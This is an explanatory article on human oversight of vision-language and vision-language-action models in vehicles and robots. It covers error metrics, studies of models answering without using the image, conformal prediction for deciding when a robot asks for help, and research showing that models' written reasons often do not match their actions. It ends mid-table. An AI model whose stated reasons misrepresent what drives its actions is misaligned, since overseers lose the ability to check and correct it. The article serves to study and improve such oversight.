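# Human oversight of vision-language models in robots, vehicles, inspection and disaster response

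## What the models do and where people oversee them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text and answers in text. For example, it can give the reading of a pressure gauge in a photograph, or list the steps for cleaning up an untidy room in a picture. Developers now connect such models to robot arms, humanoids, cars, trucks and inspection robots, and emergency services have begun to use them to interpret images of damage. Human oversight covers the ways people check the model's output, correct it, or stop the machine before the output does harm. People can reread a wrong answer on a screen, but a robot arm that acts on one may hit someone before anyone has read it.

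### From image to text, and from text to movement

A typical VLM first cuts the image into small squares. An image encoder, which is a neural network trained on pictures, turns each square into a list of numbers, and a further layer converts those lists into the format that the model's language part uses for words. Software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them in the same way. From this combined sequence the language part computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. For an image v and a question q, the probability of an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ is

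p(y₁, …, yₙ | v, q) = p(y₁ | v, q) × p(y₂ | v, q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

These probabilities apply to the wording of an answer and may not match the chance that the answer is true. An answer based on a misread image can be as fluent as a good one.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot movements. Each training example pairs camera images and an instruction with the movement that carried out the instruction, often recorded while a person operated the robot by hand or from a distance. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, established the approach. It outputs movements as tokens, the same way a VLM outputs text. Each component of a movement is divided into 256 steps, and each step has a token, so a short string of tokens encodes how far the gripper should shift, turn and close. Some later designs, such as π0 from the start-up Physical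 Intelligence, instead output continuous joint movements at up to 50 commands a second, which is far too fast for a person to approve each command.

Many robots use a VLM to plan and a VLA to control movement. The newest large example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family (30 July 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that can control an entire humanoid and a separate VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), that interprets instructions, works out the steps and tracks progress. This planner takes text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer streams video to the planner and registers a VLA or a navigation program as a tool, which the planner calls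 to move the robot. Any developer can use the planner, but Google DeepMind gives the VLA only to early-access partners, so outsiders can test the planning far more easily than the movement.

The notation in *VagueBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, makes the loop explicit. At step t the planner f receives the instruction I, the current observation oₜ and the history hₜ, and produces a plan:

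zₜ = f(I, oₜ, hₜ)

Carrying out the plan in the environment E then yields a new observation and a longer history:

(oₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) = E(zₜ, oₜ, hₜ)

A person can usually read the plan zₜ but not what happens inside E, which includes every movement of the VLA. An early mistake also enters the history, and later plans build on it.

### Three jobs for a model

In the most direct use, the model chooses an action and the machine carries it out unless something intervenes. Li Auto (2026), a Chinese carmaker, announced on 1 October that it had sent its driving model, MACH VLA 2.0, to nearly one million cars in September. In its next monthly update, the company scheduled version 2.5 for November (Li Auto, 2026). According to Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the model combines perception, prediction and planning in one network. The company calls the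 product assisted driving, which leaves a driver at the wheel to correct it. It claims significant improvements in anticipating risk, but its business review doesn't give a crash rate, an error rate or a count of how often drivers take over.

A single network can also make checking harder. When the software has separate parts, an engineer can check whether the car detected a pedestrian, and then what it planned to do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, keeps some of that separation. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model produces explicit lists of objects and road features alongside its internal representations, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory the model generates.

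In the second job, the model advises and a person acts. For example, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, patrols a plant and photographs points of interest. A VLM in the company's Orbit software then answers prepared prompts about the pictures and flags problems such as a spill or a missing fire extinguisher. Staff receive the results through dashboards and custom alerts, which Boston Dynamics markets to people across the plant. On 8 April 2026, the company moved all customers of its AIVI-Learning inspection service to Google's Gemini models, including ER 2's predecessor. Six days later, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presented that predecessor, with gauge reading as a leading example. AIVI-Learning also counts pallets, estimates how full a sight glass is and displays the reasoning behind an answer.

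Boston Dynamics promises higher accuracy but publishes no figures for accuracy, missed defects or false alarms. It also updates the models in the cloud without any action by the customer. After an update, an inspector who has learned over several months which readings need a second look may find that the model now makes mistakes on different readings.

A model can also monitor a system it does not control. Avride's sidewalk delivery robots steer themselves, while a VLM in the cloud alerts remote staff to unusual scenes. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026) does not report how often the VLM misses such scenes or sends needless alerts.

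One model may do several of these jobs at once. Gemini Robotics ER 2 picks the next step, judges whether the last one succeeded and, as Hansen and Xu report, halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. The action and the check on it then depend on the same reading of the camera feed, so a failure to detect a person may affect both. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which concerns the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, calls the automatic stop "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its stricter terms for ER 2, the company tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, and names healthcare and transportation as examples.

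### Four roles for a person

People can oversee the machine before it carries out a plan, while it does so, when it sends them a question, and after the run ends. These points differ mainly in whether the person or the machine sets the pace and in how much of the scene the person can see.

Approving each action beforehand gives a person the most control but slows the machine, which must wait for an answer. How long it can wait depends on the task. A maintenance manager may take an hour over a flagged gauge, while a robot holding a full pan needs an answer much sooner. The person receives a proposed step in words, perhaps with the image it is based on. Steps much smaller than this come too quickly for a person to approve. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions; 300 decisions in five minutes would mean one approval every second. In practice a person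 approves "put the watering can in the bin" and leaves the grip, the path and the force to the VLA, so the robot can still grasp the can badly even if the plan is sound.

A supervisor who can stop the machine has to notice trouble, decide what to do and act in the time between the first visible sign and the harm, minus the time the machine needs to stop. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to respond travels about 42 metres before braking begins. The driver can see the road and whatever the dashboard displays, but may have no indication that the software has misread an object ahead. Google DeepMind illustrates the deadline with a video of a child near an electrical outlet, in which the model marks 3.5 seconds into the clip as the last moment to step in. That is the model's estimate for a recorded scene, and a person watching live would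 not know that the time to step in was already running out.

When a person's role is to answer when asked, the system chooses the moment. It pauses and sends a help request to the person, who may have been busy with something else. The person gets only what the system sends: the question, some images and perhaps a set of options. How long they can take to answer depends on whether the system can safely stand still. A robot at a workbench can usually wait, but a car stopped in a live lane obstructs traffic, which is the difficulty in remote assistance for robotaxis. If the system registers no doubt, it sends no request, and the person may not learn of its mistakes. Google DeepMind has begun to measure whether systems recognize when they need help, using its ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark. According to Parada, the benchmark tests, among other things, whether the planner can predict that a task is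 impossible and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain. Her announcement includes no scores and refers readers to a technical report.

Someone reviewing an episode afterwards can take hours or weeks, and can have the full recording, the model's outputs and knowledge of how the episode ended. The review can only help prevent later accidents, though, and there may be too much driving for people to review it all. Waymo counted well over 100 million driverless miles by December 2025. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is more than three million hours of driving, or over 1,600 working years for one viewer. Waymo therefore uses an AI system, which it calls the Critic, to search the driving logs for poor or unusual behaviour. Anyone who reviews only the drives the Critic selects will not see the bad driving it misses. Waymo does not disclose what share of bad driving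 the Critic finds or how much of its output people examine.

### Counting misses, false alarms and misplaced confidence

Whether any of these roles works depends on how often the model errs and in which direction. We can define the measures with an invented example in which an inspection robot takes 1,000 photographs and 50 of them show a real defect.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
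|---|---|---|---|
| Defect present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No defect | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real defects or hazards that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The other ten defects never reach the inspector's queue. A false alarm is a flag where there is no defect. The model raises 95 false alarms, which is 10% of the sound items but about 70% of the 135 flags in the queue.

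Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89.5%. It is a poor measure when defects are rare, because a model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same photographs with a recall of zero.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of its answers that are correct, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Only 40 of the model's 135 flags are correct, so calibrated confidence in them would be about 30%. If it attached 90% confidence to each flag, it would be badly overconfident. When it passes an item as sound, it is right 855 times out of 865, so a confidence of 99% would be approximately correct. Calibration alone does not make the output useful, because a model that gave every flag 30% confidence would be well calibrated over the whole queue but would not help the inspector tell the 40 real defects from the 95 false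 ones.

In Google's published results for ER 2, Hansen and Xu divide the progress of a task into five bands, from just begun to nearly done, and report that the model assigns video frames to the right band 57.4% of the time, better than the competing models they tested. For locating a critical moment in a video, such as the point at which to stop pouring coffee, they report 91.3% accuracy and an average distance of 0.96 seconds from the true moment. An error of that size matters near people, because an arm moving at half a metre a second covers almost half a metre in that time. Readers can't work out from these figures how often the model would miss a dangerous event or stop a robot for no reason. Hansen and Xu also don't give the number of trials or the failure rate for the halting of the humanoid.

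### What kind of system the evidence concerns

Evidence on oversight rarely comes from the newest commercial models. Many published tests use small open VLMs because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect their internal values. Such tests can show that a kind of error exists and that a remedy works on the tested model. Error rates may be much higher or lower in a system such as ER 2.

The VLM's own contribution is hard to isolate in vehicles. Kodiak's *LLMs Take the Wheel*, an undated company account of self-driving trucks, describes a VLM in the perception software that checks the scene against phrases such as "emergency vehicles" during each processing cycle. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road, where the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Kodiak publishes no error figures for its VLM, and Waymo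 does not say how often the signal changes what its cars do. Records of how remote staff help such vehicles are therefore evidence about how people work with the automated driving system as a whole.

Much of what researchers know about human attention and trust comes from older automation without language models. Findings about how long a person can watch for a rare event probably also apply to people overseeing VLMs, since they depend more on the task of watching than on the software. Findings about trust are less certain to apply, because a VLM can attach a plausible written explanation to a wrong answer, while a conventional alarm only gives a signal.

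## Model errors that a human overseer cannot easily see

A VLM can misread an image, but it can also answer a question about a scene with little or no use of the image. Someone who reads only the text can't tell such an answer from one based on the image.

### How an answer can bypass the image

A VLM's answer may depend only weakly on the image, even after training. If most training questions about a moving car have the answer "going ahead", the model can reduce its training error by making that answer likely whatever the picture shows. When someone later asks about a new scene, the words of the question already favour "going ahead", and a blurred or ambiguous image may not shift the probabilities enough to change the answer. Once the model has started giving an answer, the rest of its explanation tends to agree with it.

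In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues asked a model whether the object at position (480, 520) in a camera image was going ahead, turning left or turning right. With the image, the model described a car in the centre of its lane, facing forward, and answered "going ahead". Without the image, it reasoned that the position was near the middle of the picture, so the object was probably a vehicle on the road, and gave the same answer.

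*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question q when it is given an image x, M(x, q), with its answer when it is given no image, M(∅, q). An answer given without an image is a "mirage" if the model responds as though it could see one. The test is less conclusive about answers given with an image. If the two answers match, the model may have ignored the image, or its answer without the image may simply have been correct.

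### DriveBench

Xie and colleagues presented the DriveBench benchmark at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025. It contains 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. They tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and black images with no visual information. The damage included fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, a crashed camera, motion blur and transmission errors.

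Damaging the images hardly changed many of the scores. On perception questions, a judging program gave GPT-4o 35.4 points with clean images, an average of 35.3 with damaged images and 36.5 with no images. The scores of people who answered a sample of the questions fell from 47.7 to 38.3 when the images were damaged, so the damage did hide useful information.

The percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice perception questions show more variation:

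| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well without images as with them, while the other three, including the largest open model, did much worse. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time. It scored 50%, which suggests that about half the questions had that answer. With clean images, the best model scored only ten percentage points higher, while people scored 93.3%. The first four models' scores may therefore have held steady because those models were getting little information from the images even when they had them.

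Three features of the usual tests hid this. First, the data were unbalanced. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement, so they resampled the questions to reduce the imbalance. Second, the tests used metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. DriveLM, a model with extra training on driving questions, led on ROUGE but scored below GPT-4o when a language model judged the same answers. Xie and colleagues attribute most of DriveLM's ROUGE advantage to its having learned the answer template. Third, the judge compared the written answer with the reference and checked whether the explanation was coherent, so a well-argued guess could score as high as an observation. Changing the judge's instructions also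 changed the scores.

The models detected some of the damage to the images. When the question mentioned the bad conditions, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20%, and the models more often replied that they could not determine the answer from the image. Such replies lower benchmark scores, but an overseer would want to see them. A system could therefore ask the model a separate question about image quality before asking it what to do. The system shouldn't rely on the reply, because the 12 models identified the type of damage correctly only 18% to 52% of the time on average.

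### Dark, blurred and blocked images

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, measured the gap between the objects in a picture and the objects a model mentions. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which every pixel has a label such as "road" or "person". They darkened, blurred or partly covered the images at three levels of severity. Separate segmentation programs then tried to label each pixel, while the VLMs received only the pictures.

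Cheng and Li defined three error rates. The hallucination rate is the share of the object types a model names that are not in the scene, averaged over N images:

hallucination rate = (1/N) × Σ (types named but absent ÷ types named)

The critical omission rate is the share of images where the model misses at least one type of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians. The safety misinterpretation rate is how often the model is wrong about whether it is safe to proceed. Suppose a street contains a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist, and the model names a car, a pedestrian and a bus. One of the three types it named, the bus, is not in the image, so the image scores 1/3 for hallucination. The image also counts as a critical omission because the model missed the cyclist.

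In the darkest images, the average overlap between one program's labels and the true ones fell from 77% to 26%. The hallucination rate of CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to phrases, rose from 17% to 22%, and its safety errors rose from 58% to 78%, but under moderate blur its safety errors fell to 24%. The models were already failing on clean images, where CLIP omitted something critical in 94% of cases and Qwen2-VL in 72%. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than Cheng and Li's conclusion that modest damage can cause severe failures.

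Part of the measured error comes from the test method. CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, only pick the top few objects from a list, which can leave out a pedestrian. Qwen2-VL's safety error rate was 98% to 100%, but at most 22% of its replies contained a usable yes or no, and Cheng and Li counted the rest as wrong. In one of their illustrations, a commercial GPT model replied "uncertain" because a large block covered much of the view. They present this reply as unreliable, but a supervisor who can stop the car might think it the best answer available.

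In the study, a good overall segmentation score did not predict good safety answers. The averages also hid local failures. In the worst images, several safety-relevant classes almost vanished from the segmentation while roads and buildings still looked right. An overseer looking at a colour-coded map of the street may not notice that a cyclist is missing.

### Newer and larger models

The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. Some newer models do much better when the image is missing. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, the option to abstain. When the testers removed the images, the model abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 driving questions that could be answered with the images. But a missing image is the easiest gap to notice, and a camera in traffic usually delivers a picture in which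 something is hidden or unclear.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested subtler changes on six open models with two to eight billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The best correctly answered 76% to 78% of yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. When the researchers added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene, the models changed their answers in only 13% to 39% of cases. An unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong, since a question about, say, a traffic light may have the same answer in fog.

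All six models in the study scored higher at night than on clear days, when there is more to see. The smallest, Moondream, scored 80% at night and 37% on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to recommend caution, such as using headlights, which is usually right in the dark. Five of the six also scored close to or below chance on negated questions about weather. Such a model may answer "yes" whether an operator asks if it is safe or unsafe to enter a junction.

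A controller can have a good safety record simply because it habitually chooses a cautious action. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs as controllers in simulated traffic. A program that always chose "slow", without using any images, travelled 16% farther than a scripted controller that knew the position of every car. It crashed in 3% of runs, compared with 38% for the scripted controller. One VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of 12 runs. The study also tested whether models understood the scene by mirroring the images, which should turn every "left" into "right". The six models in this test made that switch in at most 13% of the cases where it applied. In a separate test of direct control, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, several models gave nearly constant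 answers or ignored the image.

Results for commercial models depend heavily on the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5, 4,751 questions from ten fields, including medicine, without the pictures. The share of questions that at least one model answered correctly was 46% overall and 61% for multiple-choice questions, where five random guessers would have reached 70%. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written so that the text alone would not give away the answer. Open models scored 40% to 69% on its basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

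The crudest error, answering confidently about a picture that isn't there, has become less common in at least some newer models. Small and medium-sized models still show fixed habits, confuse left and right, and have trouble with "not". None of these studies covers Gemini Robotics ER 2 or the network in a production car. Text placed in a scene can also mislead a model.

### Whether the written reason explains the decision

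Many vision-language-action models for driving write a reason before they output a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing". An overseer can use the reason to check the path only if the two are connected. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and some designs produce both the text and the path from the same visual features. In those designs, the path need not depend on the text.

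Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the connection by editing the reasons of four VLAs. They kept the images the same, changed the reason (from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for instance) and let the model compute a new path. Since any new wording might move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

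effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

Here the shift is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For scale, the shift was also measured with the cameras blanked.

The effect was strongest in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5. Reversing the decision in its text moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is about 19% of the 3.28 metres for blank cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had an effect averaging about 3% on the same scale, while deleting the reason or replacing it with dots had an effect of about 16%. These two models apparently need some text in that position but make little use of its meaning.

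Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Some of the mismatches may come from the measure, because a path that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end on the right. AutoVLA is perhaps the more instructive case for an overseer, because its reasons usually match its paths, yet changing the reasons hardly changes the paths. The model probably produces both from the same image, so misreading the image could lead to a wrong path and a matching wrong reason.

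The reasons did change with the scene, since a model no longer mentioned the object it had named after the team erased it. However, the model's new path did not always match its new reasons.

Two other studies support the same conclusion, with less evidence on this question. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what was causing the car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. Models that answered more accurately did not predict better paths (a correlation of −0.1, though 13 models is a small sample). In one scene, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones, and its path stayed the same. To build the benchmark, they also had Claude Opus 4.6, a larger commercial model, describe which objects influenced the car in each scene. Human reviewers had to correct 46% of these descriptions. Most corrections changed an object's causal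 role, often from a cause to something irrelevant. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have contributed to these errors.

Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after training that rewarded good driving. The paths often improved where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. They then trained a planner with a second model that checks whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description and the path fits both. This planner scored 4% higher on their faithfulness measure than the best existing method. They point out that a model could pass every such check and still compute its path in a way that its stated reasons don't describe. An overseer therefore has good grounds to stop the machine when the reason and the path contradict each other, but agreement is weak evidence that either is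 right.

### What an overseer needs besides the model's words

The overseer needs to see the raw image when the model uses it. People did far better than every model on DriveBench's clean images, so an overseer who looks at the image before reading the model's explanation can catch many confident guesses, including those that a well-written explanation might otherwise persuade them to accept. The image doesn't help much when the camera is the problem, since people also did worse with damaged images. In that case, the overseer needs a second sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar, which can measure the distance to a car in fog.

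A model's check of its own answer is not independent, because the same bias may affect both answers. de Curtò and colleagues tested a better division of work in their simulator. A conventional program measured positions from the image and made the left-right decisions. Two VLMs judged only whether there was a hazard ahead. Each judged the original image and a mirrored copy, and two of the four votes were enough to report a hazard. On 272 new images, this method was right 96% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemma 4, the better-known of the two models, on its own. When the system passed tied votes to a conventional controller, the VLMs' votes still decided 82% of cases.

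These were simple computer-drawn scenes viewed from above, with a ruler in the picture, and measuring distances in a real street is much harder. Mirroring also can't expose a model that reports danger everywhere, because the model gives the same answer for the original and the mirrored picture. Showing the model a blank picture can expose this error, and an operator can run that test before relying on a model and again after each update.

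## How a robot decides to ask a person for help

A robot that can ask for help needs a rule for when to do so. The simplest rule is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. But unless that confidence is calibrated, a developer who picks an arbitrary threshold, such as 80%, can't know how many mistakes will get through. Researchers therefore set the threshold by checking how much confidence the model assigned to the right answer in cases where people already know it.

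### Setting the level from known cases

The usual technique is conformal prediction, which turns confidence scores into a list of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robot planning in a system called KnowNo. Its planner was a text-only language model that worked from a written description of the scene, but other researchers have since adapted the method to VLMs and VLAs.

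Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model first writes four possible next steps. The software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers with a single letter, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in the five options. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would work badly because a sentence's length affects its probability.

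To calibrate the system, developers collect n situations like those the robot will meet and mark the correct option in each. For every situation they compute

score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

A high score means that the model assigned low confidence to the right answer. The developers sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where e is the error rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q, and these options form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot acts on it; otherwise, it asks a person.

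With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.28. Three situations, simplified to three options each, show what follows:

| Confidence in each option | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61, 0.22, 0.17 | The first | Acts |
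| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | The first two | Asks which one |
| 0.93 (a wrong option), 0.05, 0.02 | The wrong one | Acts, and makes a mistake |

The correct option had a confidence of at least 0.28 in 90 of the 99 calibration cases, so an option at 0.22 is seldom the right one. This makes it reasonable for the robot to act at a confidence of 0.61.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90, which keeps the correct option on the list. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the share of correct plans stayed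 at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks, up from 67%.

The confident mistake in the last row is harder to deal with, because the rule uses only the confidence scores. A VLM that falls back on typical answers and makes little use of the image could produce many such mistakes. If they make up less than about a tenth of the calibration cases, they fit within the accepted error rate and the robot will go on making them. If they are more common, the confidence cutoff drops. Suppose that in 15 of the 99 cases the correct option had a confidence of only 0.05. The 90th smallest score is then 0.95, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.05. It then asks for help with nearly everything, including the situation it handled correctly in the first row.

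### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which a person chose the answer. Suppose the robot meets 100 situations, asks in 60 and acts alone in 40. The guarantee allows the correct option to be missing from the list about ten times. If all ten fell among the 40 where the robot acted alone, a quarter of its unchecked actions would be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. The robot could also fail every time in a rare kind of situation. If three instructions in 100 involve a metal bowl near a microwave, it could get all three wrong and remain well within the limit. An overseer would want to know the error rate among the actions that nobody checked, which developers have to measure separately.

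The average also depends on which calibration cases the developers happened to collect. With 99 cases and a 10% target error rate, about one calibration set in 100 would give a true success rate below 82% instead of the intended 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold slightly so that the target would hold for 99 calibration sets in 100. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

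The guarantee also assumes that the written description of the scene is correct, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. A misread image would cause an error earlier in the process, because the list of options would describe objects that are not there. The person might notice this, but only if the robot asks for help.

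### Long tasks and unfamiliar buildings

A rule that works for one decision can fail over a series of them. If the correct option is on the list 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it is on the list at all ten steps of a task only 35% of the time. The steps in a real task aren't independent, though, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole tasks. Each calibration task contributes one score, based on the step where the model gave the correct option the least confidence. The threshold must then be loose enough to include the correct option even at the least confident step of most tasks, which makes the lists longer and the questions more frequent. Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to preferences it only partly knew. They aimed for correct plans in 75%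 of trials and got 76%, with the robot asking for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested four programs that follow written directions through photographed buildings, choosing at each step whether to move to a nearby viewpoint or stop. When they pooled the steps from all routes and calibrated on them individually, with an accepted error rate of 30%, two of the programs produced lists that contained only their first choice, so a robot relying on those lists would never ask for help. This happened because most steps on a route are easy. Under one common scoring method, a correct first choice gets a score of zero. If the first choice is right at 70% or more of the steps, the threshold is also zero, and only the first choice can pass.

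Feliren and colleagues instead took one score from each route, based on its worst step, and adjusted the scores for how confident the program was. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes with the correct action on every list was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings that were not in the calibration data, that share fell below the target, even though the average over single steps still met it. A route fails at its first uncorrected wrong turn, so a developer who reports only the average per step can miss this shortfall.

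The same problem arises whenever the robot's operating conditions change, such as with a new camera, a night shift or a rearranged warehouse. The calculation cannot detect that the new situations no longer resemble the old ones, so a separate monitor has to.

### Signs of trouble during a movement

KnowNo chooses among a few written steps, which a person can read, but a VLA outputs movements, and its errors often build up gradually as the gripper drifts away from the object. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested whether the probabilities of the movement tokens can be used to detect these errors before the task fails.

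One method uses π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence that, unlike the company's π0, produces movements as tokens. For each token, the method computes four numbers. One measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the vocabulary, and another how improbable the chosen token was. The other two estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and how much from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small classifier with about 300,000 parameters uses the whole sequence to predict whether the robot should ask for help before it makes the next short movement.

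The classifier needs examples of when help was necessary. Karli and colleagues recorded 160 runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen, on tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot, and labelled them in two ways. For the detailed labels, an annotator judged whether each planned movement would bring the task closer to completion. The cheap labels recorded only whether the whole run succeeded. For comparison, they also set a conformal threshold on the average spread of the probabilities. These are the results on the detailed labels:

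| Method | Requests made at a step that needed help | Steps needing help at which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on detailed labels | 80% | 78% |
| Classifier trained on run outcomes | 85% | 19% |
| Conformal threshold | 32% | 82% |

Karli and colleagues set the conformal threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, and it missed 18%. But their figures imply that the robot asked for help at about 70% of all steps, when only about 27% needed it. Conformal prediction can only set a threshold on the score it is given. Here that score was a single number for a whole movement, which did little to separate good movements from bad ones, so a threshold low enough to flag the bad ones also flagged most of the good ones.

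The classifier with detailed labels also asked for help earlier. In failed runs, it first asked after an average of 5.6 steps out of about 15, compared with 7.9 for the classifier trained on outcomes. But it made more requests in successful runs, averaging 0.7 per run compared with 0.1. Karli and colleagues scored the requests against labels and did not have a person answer them, so their results don't show how many failures a timely answer would have prevented. They also acknowledge that the detailed labels are partly subjective, because annotators may disagree about what counts as progress.

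### Clarifying the instruction or taking the controls

A robot may need help because the instruction is unclear or because it can't do what the instruction requires. The user can clarify an instruction in one sentence, but if the robot lacks the skill, someone may have to steer the arm by hand, which takes far more effort. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that tries to tell these two cases apart.

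A control program first proposes ten possible movements. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images, generates a short video of each movement's predicted result. One Gemini model describes the videos. A second Gemini model, the verifier, judges which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns the verifier's confidence scores into a list of options. If the list contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains more than one option, the robot asks the user a question, such as which of two bins to use. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls. The recorded corrections are later used to train an addition to the control program.

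The verifier was overconfident at first. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten proposed movements end at the right-hand hole, the verifier tends to choose that hole without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. The researchers therefore had the verifier list the possible intentions, estimate how likely each one was, and then rate the movements separately for each. Standard step-by-step reasoning worked worse because the model found ambiguity almost everywhere, and in some tests the robot asked for clarification nearly every time.

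For the calibration they used 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They then tried the system on a real arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. These are the outcomes for 20 ambiguous instructions:

| System | Succeeded | Chose a movement that failed | Rightly stopped for help | Stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM verifier without calibration | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
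| With calibration and questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| After training on the corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

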